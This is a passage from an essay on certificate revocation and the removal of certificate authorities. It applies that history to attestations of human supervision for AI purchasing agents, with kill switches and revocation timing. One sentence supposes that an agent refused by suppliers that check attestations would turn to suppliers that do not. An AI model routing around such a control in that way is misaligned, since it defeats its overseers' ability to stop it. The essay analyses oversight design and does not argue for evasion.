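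Zane Lucas of Trustico replied on the mailing list that no keys had been compromised. He said he had lost confidence in how Symantec had managed his company's account, that the agreement made the reseller the customer, and that the system meant to replace the certificates had failed. A customer in the same discussion explained that Trustico had the keys because its website offered to generate them, and had once done so by default. Whatever Lucas's reasons, a private key that a reseller has kept and sent by email is no longer private, so DigiCert was right to revoke those certificates, and right to refuse to revoke the other 27,000 or so until it saw evidence.

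But a strict demand for evidence can hurt a real victim. Ryan Sleevi of Google described how an attacker broke into the registry for Togo's domain, .tg, and obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate for google.tg. Google didn't have the attacker's private key, and its servers didn't support the automatic tests Let's Encrypt used to confirm control of a domain. Let's Encrypt was able to revoke the certificate, after consulting third parties, because the rules gave it some discretion. Sleevi pointed out that an authority could use the same discretion to refuse a justified request.

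### A court order against DigiCert

In July 2024 DigiCert discovered a mistake in one of its domain checks. Applicants had to publish a random value in the domain's DNS records, with an underscore in front to distinguish it from ordinary host names. DigiCert had sometimes left out the underscore. Nobody reported an attack, but the rules required DigiCert to revoke all 83,267 affected certificates within 24 hours.

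*DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's incident report, gives the sequence of events. DigiCert notified its customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. One customer, Alegeus Technologies, which runs websites where Americans manage health benefits, sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract. At 19:01 on 30 July, about three and a half hours before the deadline, the court issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban on an action until a judge can consider the case properly. The ban was to last up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. Less than an hour after the order, DigiCert postponed the revocation for all its customers. It finished on 3 August, five days after the notice.

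The order protected 72 certificates and was probably not the main cause of the delay. DigiCert had already spent much of the day discussing hospitals and other critical services with browser makers. Chrome's representatives said they had no authority to grant exceptions, but they didn't insist on the deadline. Many customers hadn't seen the notice, some took it for phishing, and most replaced certificates by hand. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out that DigiCert did have a reason to meet the deadline, since Chrome had announced a month earlier that it would drop Entrust, partly for late revocations.

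Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert, and that the whole problem was DigiCert's fault. It called the deadline "self-imposed", although the CA/Browser Forum had set it. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a CA/Browser Forum presentation, noted that the court had not received all the contract documents and that the rules require customers to accept immediate revocation. Nobody in the case spoke for the people who rely on certificates when they visit websites.

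The two sides soon settled, but Palmer (2025), in *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation*, worried that other unprepared customers would copy Alegeus. He suggested making the deadline too short for anyone to reach a court, or removing any authority that revokes late, whatever the reason. Roman Fischer objected that the second rule would pressure people to break the law to save their business. Suchan Seo doubted that a shorter deadline would help, since a court might order the authority to publish a new revocation list that omits the certificate.

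### Letting certificates expire

Authorities are now giving up live checks. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. At its busiest that year, the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, because even an authority that keeps no record of who visits which site could store that data by accident, or a government could force it to collect the data. Google's certificate authority planned to follow but postponed the change to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

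Browser makers and authorities have also agreed to make certificates expire sooner. The first common rules allowed website certificates to last 60 months. The limit had fallen to 398 days by March 2026, when the current schedule cut it to 200. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Apple proposed the schedule, which 25 authorities and all four voting browser makers approved in April 2025. Five authorities abstained.

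The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that a certificate describes the facts at the moment of issue, and that these become less likely to hold as time passes. Revocation depends on several parties, who often act late or not at all. Almost all software, however, checks the expiry date, and it can do so without contacting anyone, so an attacker can't block the check. Certificates valid for seven days or less are exempt from the revocation deadlines.

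An administrator who replaces certificates by hand will have to do it about eight times a year under the 47-day limit. Most will presumably automate the job, which would also make the next mass revocation easier. But DigiCert found that some customers with automation still couldn't replace their certificates within a day.

### One order a minute

Expiry dates matter even more for the purchasing agent, which can do a lot in a day. Suppose it places one order a minute around the clock, and O stops watching at a random moment. The issuer renews the attestation only if it confirms that O is working. The supplier checks only the signature and the expiry date.

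If the attestation is valid for L minutes, the lapse comes on average halfway through, so the supplier accepts L/2 more orders.

| Attestation valid for | Average number of orders after the lapse | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 262,800 | 525,600 |
| 200 days | 144,000 | 288,000 |
| 47 days | 33,840 | 67,680 |
| One day | 720 | 1,440 |
| One hour | 30 | 60 |
| Five minutes | 2.5 | 5 |

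A slower agent does proportionally less damage. One that places ten orders a day would place an average of 1,825 unsupervised orders under a one-year attestation. A 47-day limit, which will be strict for websites, would still be long for a busy agent.

A more careful supplier also checks whether the issuer has revoked the attestation. For this check to work, somebody has to notice that O has stopped, the issuer has to publish the revocation, and the supplier has to receive it. Say O's software crashes at nine on a Friday evening and an employee notices at nine on Monday morning, 60 hours later. The issuer takes another 24 hours to publish the revocation. The supplier downloads the list of revocations once a day, which adds 12 hours on average. The total delay is 96 hours, or 5,760 orders.

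Occasionally the attestation expires first. For a total delay of d minutes, no longer than L, the average number of orders is

d − d²/(2L),

which comes to about 5,730 for a one-year attestation. That is a huge improvement on 262,800, but still eight times as many as a one-day attestation allows without any revocation. Adding this slow revocation process to the one-day attestation would achieve nothing, because the attestation would always expire first.

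The calculation assumes that somebody reports every lapse. Three weeks after Heartbleed, authorities had revoked fewer than 13% of the exposed certificates. If only 13% of supervision lapses led to revocation, and the rest continued until the attestation expired, the average would be about 229,000 orders. The real share could be higher, because O may want to report a customer that has stopped paying, or lower, because the buyer would be reporting itself.

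Fully automatic revocation could be much faster. If O's software reports a broken connection within a minute, the issuer publishes it within another, and the supplier checks with the issuer on every order, only about two orders get through. But the issuer then has to answer a query for every order, and it learns who buys from whom, which is the same privacy problem that led Let's Encrypt to drop OCSP.

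The supplier is in a better position than a browser to fail closed, because an order for parts can usually wait an hour and a person loading a web page won't. A dishonest buyer would also find it harder to block the check, because it doesn't control the connection between the supplier and the issuer. Stapling would give the buyer more influence, because its agent would deliver the issuer's answer and could keep presenting yesterday's "good" until that answer expired. The lifetime of the answer would then matter as much as the lifetime of the attestation.

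### A new signature on an old check

Frequent renewal helps only if the issuer rechecks supervision each time. Suppose the issuer examines O's supervision once a year. Between examinations, its software signs a new five-minute attestation for any agent that proves it still has its key. If O stops supervising at a random moment, the software keeps signing until the next examination, half a year later on average. In that time the supplier accepts 262,800 unsupervised orders, the same number as with a one-year attestation, even though no attestation it sees is more than five minutes old.

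The new rules for websites allow an authority to issue short-lived certificates based on an old check. The 10-day limit planned for 2029 applies only to checks of domain control, and an authority may still rely on its check of a company's name and address for 398 days. It could check the company register once and then issue nine 47-day certificates in a row. This does little harm because companies rarely change their names, but supervision of an AI agent can stop overnight.

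An issuer could repeat some checks every few minutes, such as whether O's software is receiving the agent's actions, but it can't stage a drill or interview O's reviewers that often. A single expiry date hides this difference, so the attestation could give a date for each claim: O's software was connected two minutes ago, O last stopped the agent in a test 40 days ago, and an auditor last visited O 300 days ago. The supplier could then decide that a 300-day-old visit is good enough for a $500 order but not for a $50,000 one.

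### The cost of an issuer that is always online

If 40,000 agents each need a new attestation every five minutes, the issuer has to sign 11.5 million a day, or about 133 a second. Let's Encrypt handles a similar number of certificates, so the volume is manageable. Outages are the harder problem, because an issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. Hardly anybody would notice if attestations lasted a year, but if they lasted five minutes, all 40,000 agents would lose theirs within minutes of each failure.

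An agent that renews early, after two thirds of an attestation's lifetime, has eight hours to spare with a one-day attestation but only 100 seconds with a five-minute one. Suppliers that lose business during outages would be tempted to fail open, as browsers did for the same reason, and accept attestations that expired an hour ago. The average number of unsupervised orders would then rise from 2.5 to 62.5.

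Constant signing also requires the issuer's signing key to be available at all times, so an intruder who reaches the signing servers, as one did at DigiNotar, can produce false attestations whenever they want. The attestations' short lifetime would limit the damage only after the issuer had shut the intruder out.

I think a certificate lifetime between an hour and a day is a sensible compromise for most buyers, with a live check for unusually large orders. A one-hour lifetime lets through 30 unsupervised orders on average and leaves 20 minutes to fix a failed renewal.

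Short lifetimes would also change the legal position. DigiCert had to act to withdraw Alegeus's certificates, and the court ordered it not to. An issuer of one-hour attestations only has to stop signing new ones. To keep the attestation from lapsing, a judge would have to order the issuer to continue vouching for supervision that it believed had ended, which is a much greater demand than waiting a week to revoke certificates. The buyer could still claim damages if the issuer was wrong.

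It could well be wrong, so the contract should settle in advance who can ask the issuer to stop. O knows best whether it is watching, but if its word is enough, O could halt all the buyer's purchases during an argument about an unpaid bill. Requiring the buyer's consent would let the buyer keep a false attestation in force. The issuer could accept O's request at once and give the buyer a quick way to appeal or to appoint another overseer. If the buyer changes overseers and the old attestation isn't withdrawn, the agent will hold two valid attestations and could go on showing the one that names O. The website owners who replaced their certificates after Heartbleed but didn't revoke the old ones created the same problem.

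### Revoking the attestation does not stop the agent

Liu and colleagues found websites still running with revoked certificates. The purchasing agent would also keep running after the issuer revoked its attestation, because it would still have its software, its passwords and the company's payment details. Suppliers that check attestations would refuse its orders, but it could go to others that don't. If its instructions are to get the parts somehow, a refusal might even lead it to those suppliers.

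To stop an agent, somebody with control over the system has to halt the program, cancel its queued orders and its access to accounts, and find any copies and sub-agents. (One draft format for agent certificates includes a field for a kill switch.) An outside issuer normally can't do any of this, because it can sign statements about the agent but has no access to the buyer's computers.

Stopping the agent doesn't withdraw the attestation either. If O halts the agent at noon and the attestation is valid until midnight, anyone who has copied the agent's key can use another program to place orders in its name for twelve hours. O therefore has to stop the agent and have the attestation revoked. If O revokes the attestation first, the supplier may refuse the agent's next message halfway through a purchase, after a deposit has been paid. Stopping the agent first lets a person finish or cancel the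 purchase while the supplier still recognises the buyer. But if someone has stolen the key, O should have the attestation revoked immediately, because halting the buyer's own agent doesn't prevent the thief from using the key.

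## 2015 onward: removing authorities that broke the rules

DigiNotar failed after an intruder broke into its poorly secured systems. Most of the authorities that browser makers have dropped since 2015 failed through their own misconduct, by skipping checks or hiding what had gone wrong. Revoking a certificate affects one website, but dropping an authority eventually cuts off every website that bought certificates from it, unless the owner moves to another authority in time.

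Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, reported the first case of this period. An intermediate authority, apparently held by a company called MCS Holdings, had issued unauthorised certificates for several Google domains. CNNIC, the organisation that runs China's .cn domain, had signed the intermediate's certificate. Almost every browser accepted CNNIC, and Google's own sites were safe in Chrome and Firefox only because of key pinning. Google and Mozilla soon stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates but let existing ones work for a while. Browser makers used variations of this compromise in nearly all the later cases.

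### Symantec and its partners

In September 2015 Google searched a public log and found a certificate for www.google.com that it had never ordered. Symantec employees had created it as a test. Symantec first reported 23 such certificates. After several corrections to its "final report", the count had risen to 164 certificates for other organisations' domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public record whose accuracy Symantec confirmed, dates the practice to 2009. Some quality assurance staff could order test certificates without review, and the employees who checked applications skipped steps for their colleagues. Symantec dismissed three people. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

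In January 2017 Andrew Ayer of SSLMate reported more suspicious certificates. They were traced to CrossCert, a South Korean company that was one of four partners able to issue certificates under Symantec's name. Investigators confirmed 127 faulty certificates. CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. SSLMate points out that Comodo stopped letting resellers check domains after its 2011 break-in, but Symantec continued the practice.

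Symantec answered that it had relied on its partners' WebTrust audits, and it blamed CrossCert's auditor. But Symantec hadn't read the audit reports closely. CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, leaving out some of the Symantec roots under which it could issue certificates. Another partner, Certisur, had never been audited against the common rules for website certificates. A third, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016, and a later audit described poorly trained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network. Symantec made Certsuperior fix these faults but didn't check the certificates it had issued in the meantime.

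Symantec's own audits were more informative. The reports for the year to November 2015 listed the test certificates, employees with unauthorised access to the issuing system, and logs that nobody reviewed. Unlike DigiNotar's auditors, who had missed serious faults, Symantec's reported them, but nobody acted. Mozilla received the reports without objecting, and later accepted that it couldn't reasonably punish Symantec for those findings. For 2016, Symantec split the year into two audits, and most of the old findings appeared only in the first. Mozilla suspected that Symantec wanted to avoid a bad report covering the whole year.

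In February 2017 Symantec closed the partner programme and conceded that auditors' assertions needed "far greater oversight than we previously expected" (Symantec, 2017). It promised to recheck more than 10,000 CrossCert certificates, and the other partners' certificates where necessary. It did not revoke all the faulty certificates, although the rules required it to.

### Too many customers to drop at once

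In 2015, Symantec had issued roughly 30% of the web's valid certificates. If a browser had rejected all of them overnight, someone visiting 20 unrelated websites in a day would have had a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.7^20) of finding at least one broken. A rival browser that still accepted the certificates would have looked better. For an authority with 0.1% of the market, the chance of finding a broken site would have been about 2%.

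Google and Apple were also Symantec's customers. Each ran its own intermediate authority under a Symantec signature. Removing trust in Symantec would have broken their own services, so they made an exception for themselves.

Browser makers agreed on a gradual plan, and Markham (2017) announced Mozilla's dates in *Mozilla's Plan for Symantec Roots*. From December 2017, Symantec's new certificates would come from another company's systems. In May 2018, Firefox would reject certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would reject most of the remaining old ones. The oldest went first because Symantec had not been required to log them all, so nobody could tell what else it had signed. The process took three years from Google's discovery, or 21 months from Ayer's report.

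### WoSign, StartCom and the false dates

WoSign, a Chinese authority, broke a rule meant to retire SHA-1, a hash function that had become too weak. Browsers would refuse any SHA-1 certificate issued in 2016 or later, but WoSign kept issuing them to some customers in 2016 and dated them December 2015. It had also secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli authority, and at first denied it. Members of Mozilla's mailing list worked out both the backdating and the purchase from public certificates and company registers.

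Mozilla and Google decided to reject WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after 21 October 2016. This test relied on dates written by a company that had just falsified some. Mozilla threatened immediate and complete removal if it found any more backdating. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

Chrome now takes a certificate's date from Certificate Transparency logs. If Google is phasing out an authority, Chrome rejects any of its certificates whose earliest signed log timestamp is later than the cut-off. To get round this, the authority would need a log operator willing to sign a false time. Owners of older certificates have until those expire to find another authority, but in the meantime users still rely on checks that Google no longer trusts. That could last 13 months under the 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes, but will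 last less than seven weeks under the 47-day limit due in 2029.

### Removal without a false certificate

In November 2022 the researchers Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman reported that TrustCor, a small authority registered in Panama, shared officers with a company that had paid app developers to include data-harvesting code. They had no evidence that TrustCor had issued a false certificate. An auditor checking how TrustCor verified domains had no reason to examine its officers' other businesses. TrustCor denied wrongdoing, but Mozilla found its answers unconvincing and rejected TrustCor certificates issued from 30 November, about three weeks after the report. Few people noticed because TrustCor had very few customers.

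Entrust was much larger. In 2024 it delayed revoking more than 26,000 Extended Validation certificates that lacked a required link to its practice statement, as daily.dev's *WebPKI and You* recounts. The missing link endangered nobody, but Google objected that Entrust repeatedly promised improvements in its incident reports and then didn't make them. In June Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates, and it eventually set the cut-off at 11 November.

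Whether Entrust deserved this is debatable. *Mozilla Entrust Issues*, a newsletter article written while Mozilla was collecting the incidents, accused the company of gross negligence but argued that its record was better than those of authorities browsers had dropped before. It urged root programs to use milder sanctions. But an authority that treats fixing a harmless mistake as optional may do the same with a dangerous one, and browser makers would find out only afterwards.

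Google used similar reasoning against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year and a policy that an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of keeping it. Chrome refused certificates they issued after 31 July 2025, two months after the announcement. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* treats the case as another failure to learn from incidents.

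### eMudhra, October 2026

The latest large case began in April 2025, when eMudhra, an Indian authority, created keys for eight intermediate certificates with almost no randomness. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a number d, and the public key is dG, the sum of d copies of a published point G. On P-384, the curve eMudhra intended to use, d should be chosen at random from about 4 × 10^115 possible values. One of eMudhra's private keys was the number 4, according to *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026). Anyone could have computed 4G and seen that it matched the public key in the certificate.

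eMudhra blamed a script error, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Nobody reported the fault for 18 months, although authorities have to pass an audit every year. On 17 October 2026 a researcher who goes by Wayne proved that he had all eight keys by signing a message with each of them. Mozilla received his report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, as Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, records. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

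The logs contained no certificates from these eight intermediates. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the researchers' disclosure page, concludes that attackers could not have used the keys against browsers that require logging. Much other software doesn't require it, and some of that software doesn't check for revocation either. Sectigo, a far bigger authority, had signed certificates for some of the same keys, so a device that dropped eMudhra's root could still accept a forged certificate through Sectigo's root.

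Blocking eight unused keys caused almost no disruption. Removing the root above them was harder because customers had to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to an early eMudhra estimate in EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public incident record, links to complaints from Firefox users who could no longer open two Indian government websites.

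eMudhra announced that it would leave the business, but it still had a second root in Chrome. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), Google explained that eMudhra had not shown convincingly that its other keys were safe. Chrome therefore set a cut-off of 16 November for new certificates under the second root.

| Authority | Case became public | Cut-off for new certificates | Certificates issued earlier |
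|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | September 2015, January 2017 | December 2017 | Rejected in stages during 2018 |
| WoSign, StartCom | August 2016 | 21 October 2016 | Chrome rejected the last in September 2017 |
| TrustCor | November 2022 | 30 November 2022 in Firefox | Valid in Firefox until expiry |
| Entrust | Spring 2024 | 11 November 2024 in Chrome | Valid until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | May 2025 | 31 July 2025 in Chrome | Valid until expiry |
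| eMudhra, second root | October 2026 | 16 November 2026 in Chrome | Valid until expiry |

### What 379 incidents had in common

Removals are the extreme cases. In *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp examined more than 1,300 reports, mainly from Mozilla's bug tracker, and collected 379 confirmed incidents up to February 2019.

| Type of incident | Number | Reported by the authority itself |
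|---|---|---|
| Certificate fields that broke the rules | 146 | 34 |
| Faulty revocation lists or status servers | 39 | 6 |
| Wrong, misleading, late or missing audit reports | 25 | 1 |
| Undisclosed intermediate authorities | 19 | 4 |
| Confirmed rogue certificates | 12 | 0 |
| Break-ins at an authority or a partner | 11 | 3 |
| All other types | 127 | 19 |

Software bugs caused 91 of the incidents, and in 69 the authority misunderstood a rule or didn't know about it. In another 52 it knew the rule but put its business first, for example by charging customers to revoke compromised certificates. Authorities reported 24 of the 91 bugs themselves but only 5 of the 52 business decisions.

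These counts are a poor way to rank authorities. DigiCert had the most incidents, 60, but it reported 22 of them itself, more than any other authority. Entrust had reported six of its eight, which tied for the best rate among authorities that reported any, but five years later Chrome announced that it was dropping Entrust.

Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* describes a newer collection of 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025. Root programs found 52% of them, automated tools run by outsiders found 14%, and the authorities themselves found only 9%. Governance failures, such as missed disclosure deadlines and breaches of an authority's own policy, rose from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Some of this rise may reflect new reporting duties, which added deadlines that authorities could miss.

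In *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, Wilson (2026) of Mozilla reached a similar conclusion after an AI-assisted review of 141 reports. Most of the problems involved disclosure or rules that authorities had not fully built into their software, and few involved weak cryptography. However, an incident database contains only problems that somebody has noticed, and by then eMudhra's guessable keys had been in public certificates for almost a year.

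### Private regulators

A root program's power comes from its users. An authority that Chrome rejects can still sign certificates, but no public website will buy a certificate that fails for most of its visitors. The companies that run root programs have their own users to protect. They can also be stricter than auditors, who risk losing a client to a competitor, because they don't depend on fees from authorities.

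Critics can fairly object that nobody elected these companies. Serrano and colleagues found that root programs reserve the right to remove an authority at their sole discretion, and that only Mozilla reviewed applications in public. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it judges its own competitors. It asks whether an authority's value exceeds its risk, a judgement that would be hard to challenge even if there were somewhere to appeal.

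Google's rules also go well beyond punishing misconduct. Some companies used public certificates to identify their own computers to each other's servers. A change to Chrome's policy ended this by reserving the accepted roots for websites, as Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority with certificates for other purposes under one of its roots, accepted that Chrome would phase out that root from 30 September 2026, according to Mozilla Bugzilla. DigiCert is moving its customers to new roots because Chrome will allow each authority only two roots from September 2027. From March 2027, another rule will produce warnings on sites that depend on a certain type of authority key, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*.

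The usual reply is that the evidence and much of the argument are public. Symantec could answer every accusation, and Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, dropped three for lack of evidence despite his annoyance that it had replied just before the deadline. Companies can also set their own copies of Chrome to keep accepting an authority that Google has removed, which helps their internal systems but not public websites. Having several root programs is less of a check than it once was, since Chrome has 78% of the market, according to Unmitigated Risk.

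Governments have tried to take back some control over which authorities browsers trust. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from state-supervised authorities, but lets them take precautions if they can substantiate a security concern. Many security researchers opposed the law because they feared it would delay removals. In 2011 the Dutch state asked Microsoft to postpone blocking DigiNotar, which gives some support to that fear.

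The record contains more evidence of slow enforcement than of rash enforcement. Across the 16 removals that the Observatory tracks, the median time from an authority's first recorded incident to its removal was 3.2 years. In 2025 Chrome's staff engaged with 18% of incidents and Mozilla's with 8%, so neither engaged with at least 74%. Microsoft accepts 346 roots, more than any other program, but its staff did not comment on governance in any of the 1,690 incidents. An appeal process would make these companies more accountable, but it might also slow removal further.

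### A bad record or an open one

A defender of the authorities could argue that the web PKI looks bad only because it publishes its mistakes. The root programs require incident reports so that others can learn from them (CCADB, the programs' shared database, 2023). Few industries invite strangers to search for their errors and discuss them on a public mailing list. Logs and checking tools also revealed thousands of small faults that nobody would have noticed in 2005.

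Some evidence supports this view. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, which tested certificates automatically against the rules, found that faulty issuance had decreased over time. Serrano and colleagues counted a rising number of incidents in the same period and blamed chronic problems at the authorities, but their method can't distinguish an increase in faults from an increase in the number of people looking for them.

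Meanwhile, the system did a lot of good. By Google's figures, between 30% and 45% of pages loaded in Chrome were encrypted in 2015, and more than 95% were around 2020. Encryption protected people on café Wi-Fi every day, whereas attackers needed both a false certificate and control of the connection to exploit a failing authority. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* credits public visibility, short-lived credentials and active enforcement with keeping the system from collapsing. But openness doesn't excuse everything in the record, since Symantec's employees were wrong to certify other people's domains whether or not anyone made it public.

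### Who could drop a careless issuer

Suppose an issuer attests to O's supervision of the purchasing agent based on a questionnaire, without staging a drill. The supplier could remove the issuer from its own list, but it would then lose the orders of every buyer that uses that issuer, and the issuer would lose only one of its thousands of relying parties. Somebody who decides for many suppliers, as browser makers decide for their users, would have much more influence.

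Agent platforms, the companies that host agents or run marketplaces for them, could refuse attestations from an issuer that broke the rules. But they would lose fees from the affected buyers, and a platform that sells its own oversight would have a reason to be hard on competitors. Cloud providers have a similar conflict, because the buyer is their customer and the cheated supplier often isn't. They publish reports about major outages of their own services but rarely about a customer's failings.

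Payment networks are better placed. They deal with both sides of a sale, can refuse a transaction and see which purchases end in a dispute. The card companies also founded a council that approves outside firms to check how merchants protect card data and publicly marks those whose work has fallen short. But dropping an issuer would cost a network transaction fees, and a rival network might pick up the business. The networks share lists of merchants that banks have expelled, but only with banks. Many companies also pay for parts by bank transfer, which doesn't go through a card network.

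An insurer that pays for unauthorised orders would have money at stake. It could charge a buyer 20% more for using a careless issuer, the kind of milder sanction critics wanted for Entrust. It might lose the customer to a cheaper insurer, but that customer would be a bad risk. The main weakness of this approach is that it may take years of claims to show that one issuer's attestations are less reliable than another's. Insurers also normally keep claim details confidential, so suppliers wouldn't learn what had happened.

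Governments could license issuers, inspect buyers and offer an appeal. They would lose little revenue by withdrawing a licence, but might find, as the Dutch did, that their own agencies depended on the issuer. They are also slow and can act only within their borders. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reports that the Indian government ordered an investigation of eMudhra. Foreign browser makers had already blocked the keys by then. Regulators publish many of their decisions but often withhold the underlying incident reports.

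The most promising combination looks like a payment network that sets the rules and insurers that share their claims data. None of these candidates has a public database of supervision failures comparable to Mozilla's record of certificate incidents. A network could create one by requiring issuers, as a condition of acceptance, to report failed drills and lapses within, say, 72 hours. Buyers would want their names left out, which would make the reports much harder for outsiders to check.

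Evidence against an issuer would be weaker for agent supervision than for websites. Ayer could find CrossCert's mistakes remotely, and anyone could test eMudhra's keys, but a lapse in supervision wouldn't show in the attestation. Whoever disciplines issuers will be tempted to concentrate on wrong dates and missing fields, because they can see those.

Staged removal would also need a new design. If attestations last an hour, a ban on new ones cuts off all the issuer's buyers within the hour. Buyers would need a long notice period, because a new issuer of supervision statements would have to examine O and stage a drill, whereas a website can get a certificate from another authority in seconds. If the careless issuer has 24,000 buyers and its competitors can together take on 100 a day, the last buyer waits 240 working days, or about 11 months. During that time the network could cap orders under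 the old attestations at $5,000 and move the buyers with the largest orders first.

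## 2024 to 2026: proposed certificates for AI agents

A payment network can discipline an issuer only for claims it made, so the wording of an agent's certificate matters. Chan and colleagues give four examples of what a certificate could cover: which tools the agent can use, how capable it is, how it handles sensitive information, and how much autonomy it is permitted. The last comes closest to supervision, but it describes only what somebody decided to allow. A buyer can sincerely forbid its agent to place large orders without a person's approval and still run software with no approval step.

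Chan and colleagues also warn that certifiers may be incompetent, or captured by the companies they certify. Their example is TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, whose privacy seals Edelman studied. They cite 2014 research that found TRUSTe often did not check the privacy policies it claimed to verify. They suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work. They leave open when an issuer should revoke an agent's certificate and what recourse the victim of a mistaken certificate would have.

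In 2026 several authors proposed answers in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author updates it. The two drafts by Raza Sharif and those by Schrock, Thallapelly, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz are individual drafts, which represent their authors' views and have no formal standing as standards.

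### Trust levels and a kill switch

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) adds a block of information about an AI agent to an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use. The block names the agent's owner and its platform, which is the software that creates and manages the agent. It also lists the agent's permitted actions, called capabilities, and gives a trust level from 0 to 4. It can include the address of a kill switch.

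An agent at level 0 may only read and observe. Level 1 adds searching and summarising, and level 2 adds sending messages and changing records. At level 3 the agent may pay, purchase and approve purchase orders. Level 4 covers actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or making a large payment, and a person must explicitly approve each one.

A higher level therefore means more authority, but it doesn't indicate how closely anyone supervises the agent. A level 3 agent can spend money repeatedly without asking anyone. The certificate also has no field for the amount at which a payment counts as large, so the supplier can't tell whether the buyer's limit is $10,000 or $10 million.

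Every certificate must carry at least one code for the kind of validation the authority performed. One of the four codes is for an agent that "operates without a human operator", but none is for an agent with an overseer.

Before issuing the certificate, the authority must confirm that the request came from a platform authorised to act for the owner, and that the owner controls the domain in the agent's name. It should also verify the company, using the Extended Validation procedures. It must check the format of the listed capabilities, for example that each name has at most 64 characters, but it doesn't have to check whether the capabilities are correct or test the kill switch.

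This division of labour is reasonable, since an outside authority can hardly know what a company allows its software to do. Domain-validated certificates work well partly because they certify so little. But Sharif's names for levels 2 and 3 are "Verified" and "Trusted", and an employee who writes the supplier's rules could easily think the authority had done the verifying.

Some suppliers wouldn't see the level. X.509 allows an authority to mark an extra block as critical, and software must then reject the certificate if it can't process the block. Sharif requires the block to be marked non-critical so that existing software keeps working. A supplier with older software could therefore accept a level 0 certificate as proof of the agent's identity and fill its order.

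The kill switch is a web address. To stop the agent, somebody sends that address a signed request with the certificate's serial number. The platform must then halt the agent at once and record who asked and why. It should also tell the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. If the address is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked.

That rule works only if the platform enforces it, usually against its own paying customer. Every outage of the kill switch would stop a working agent, and an engineer with a backlog of orders would be tempted to turn the rule off. Browser makers gave in to the same pressure over revocation checks, but outsiders could test browsers, whereas the supplier can't see how the buyer's platform reacts to an outage. Sharif also doesn't specify who may send a stop request, so it is unclear whether O can.

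Testing the switch is awkward too, because a halted agent is not allowed to resume under the same certificate. The buyer therefore needs a new one after each test. This hardly matters when certificates last an hour, but a buyer whose certificate lasts a year has a reason to delay testing.

For revocation, Sharif proposes that the supplier ask for the certificate's status at every interaction and that the authority update its answers within 60 seconds. If an agent places one order a minute, about one order would get through after the authority revokes the certificate. These checks cause the same loss of privacy as browsers' OCSP checks. The authority also still has to learn that O is absent before it can revoke anything.

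The sample certificate in the draft is for a purchasing agent. It names Samsung Electronics as the owner and CrossCert, whose employees overrode warnings in Symantec's software, as the issuer. The sample is an illustration and doesn't mean that either company uses the profile. It is valid from 20 July 2026 to 20 July 2027, which Sharif's guidelines permit for long-lived agents. The agent has trust level 2, but its capabilities include "purchase" and "approve_po", which both require level 3. A supplier that followed the draft would have to refuse every order from this agent, even though the authority would have broken no rule by issuing the certificate.

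### A trust score

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, published in April (Sharif, 2026), proposes a stricter design, though the document passed its stated expiry date on 10 October. Its certificates last one hour by default and 24 hours at most. The authority must record each one in at least one public log, and relying parties must reject certificates without the log's signed timestamp. Revocation lists come out at least every minute. When an authority revokes an agent's certificate, it also revokes those of all its sub-agents.

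Instead of five levels, APKI gives each agent a score from 0 to 100. A new agent can earn up to 30 points for the strength of the evidence about it, 20 for its owner's reputation, and 15 each for information about its model and its code. The last 20 depend on its history. Financial operations require 80 points, so an agent without a history needs full marks for everything else. The score then falls unless good reports come in. After t hours without any, a score of s becomes

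max(0, s − rt),

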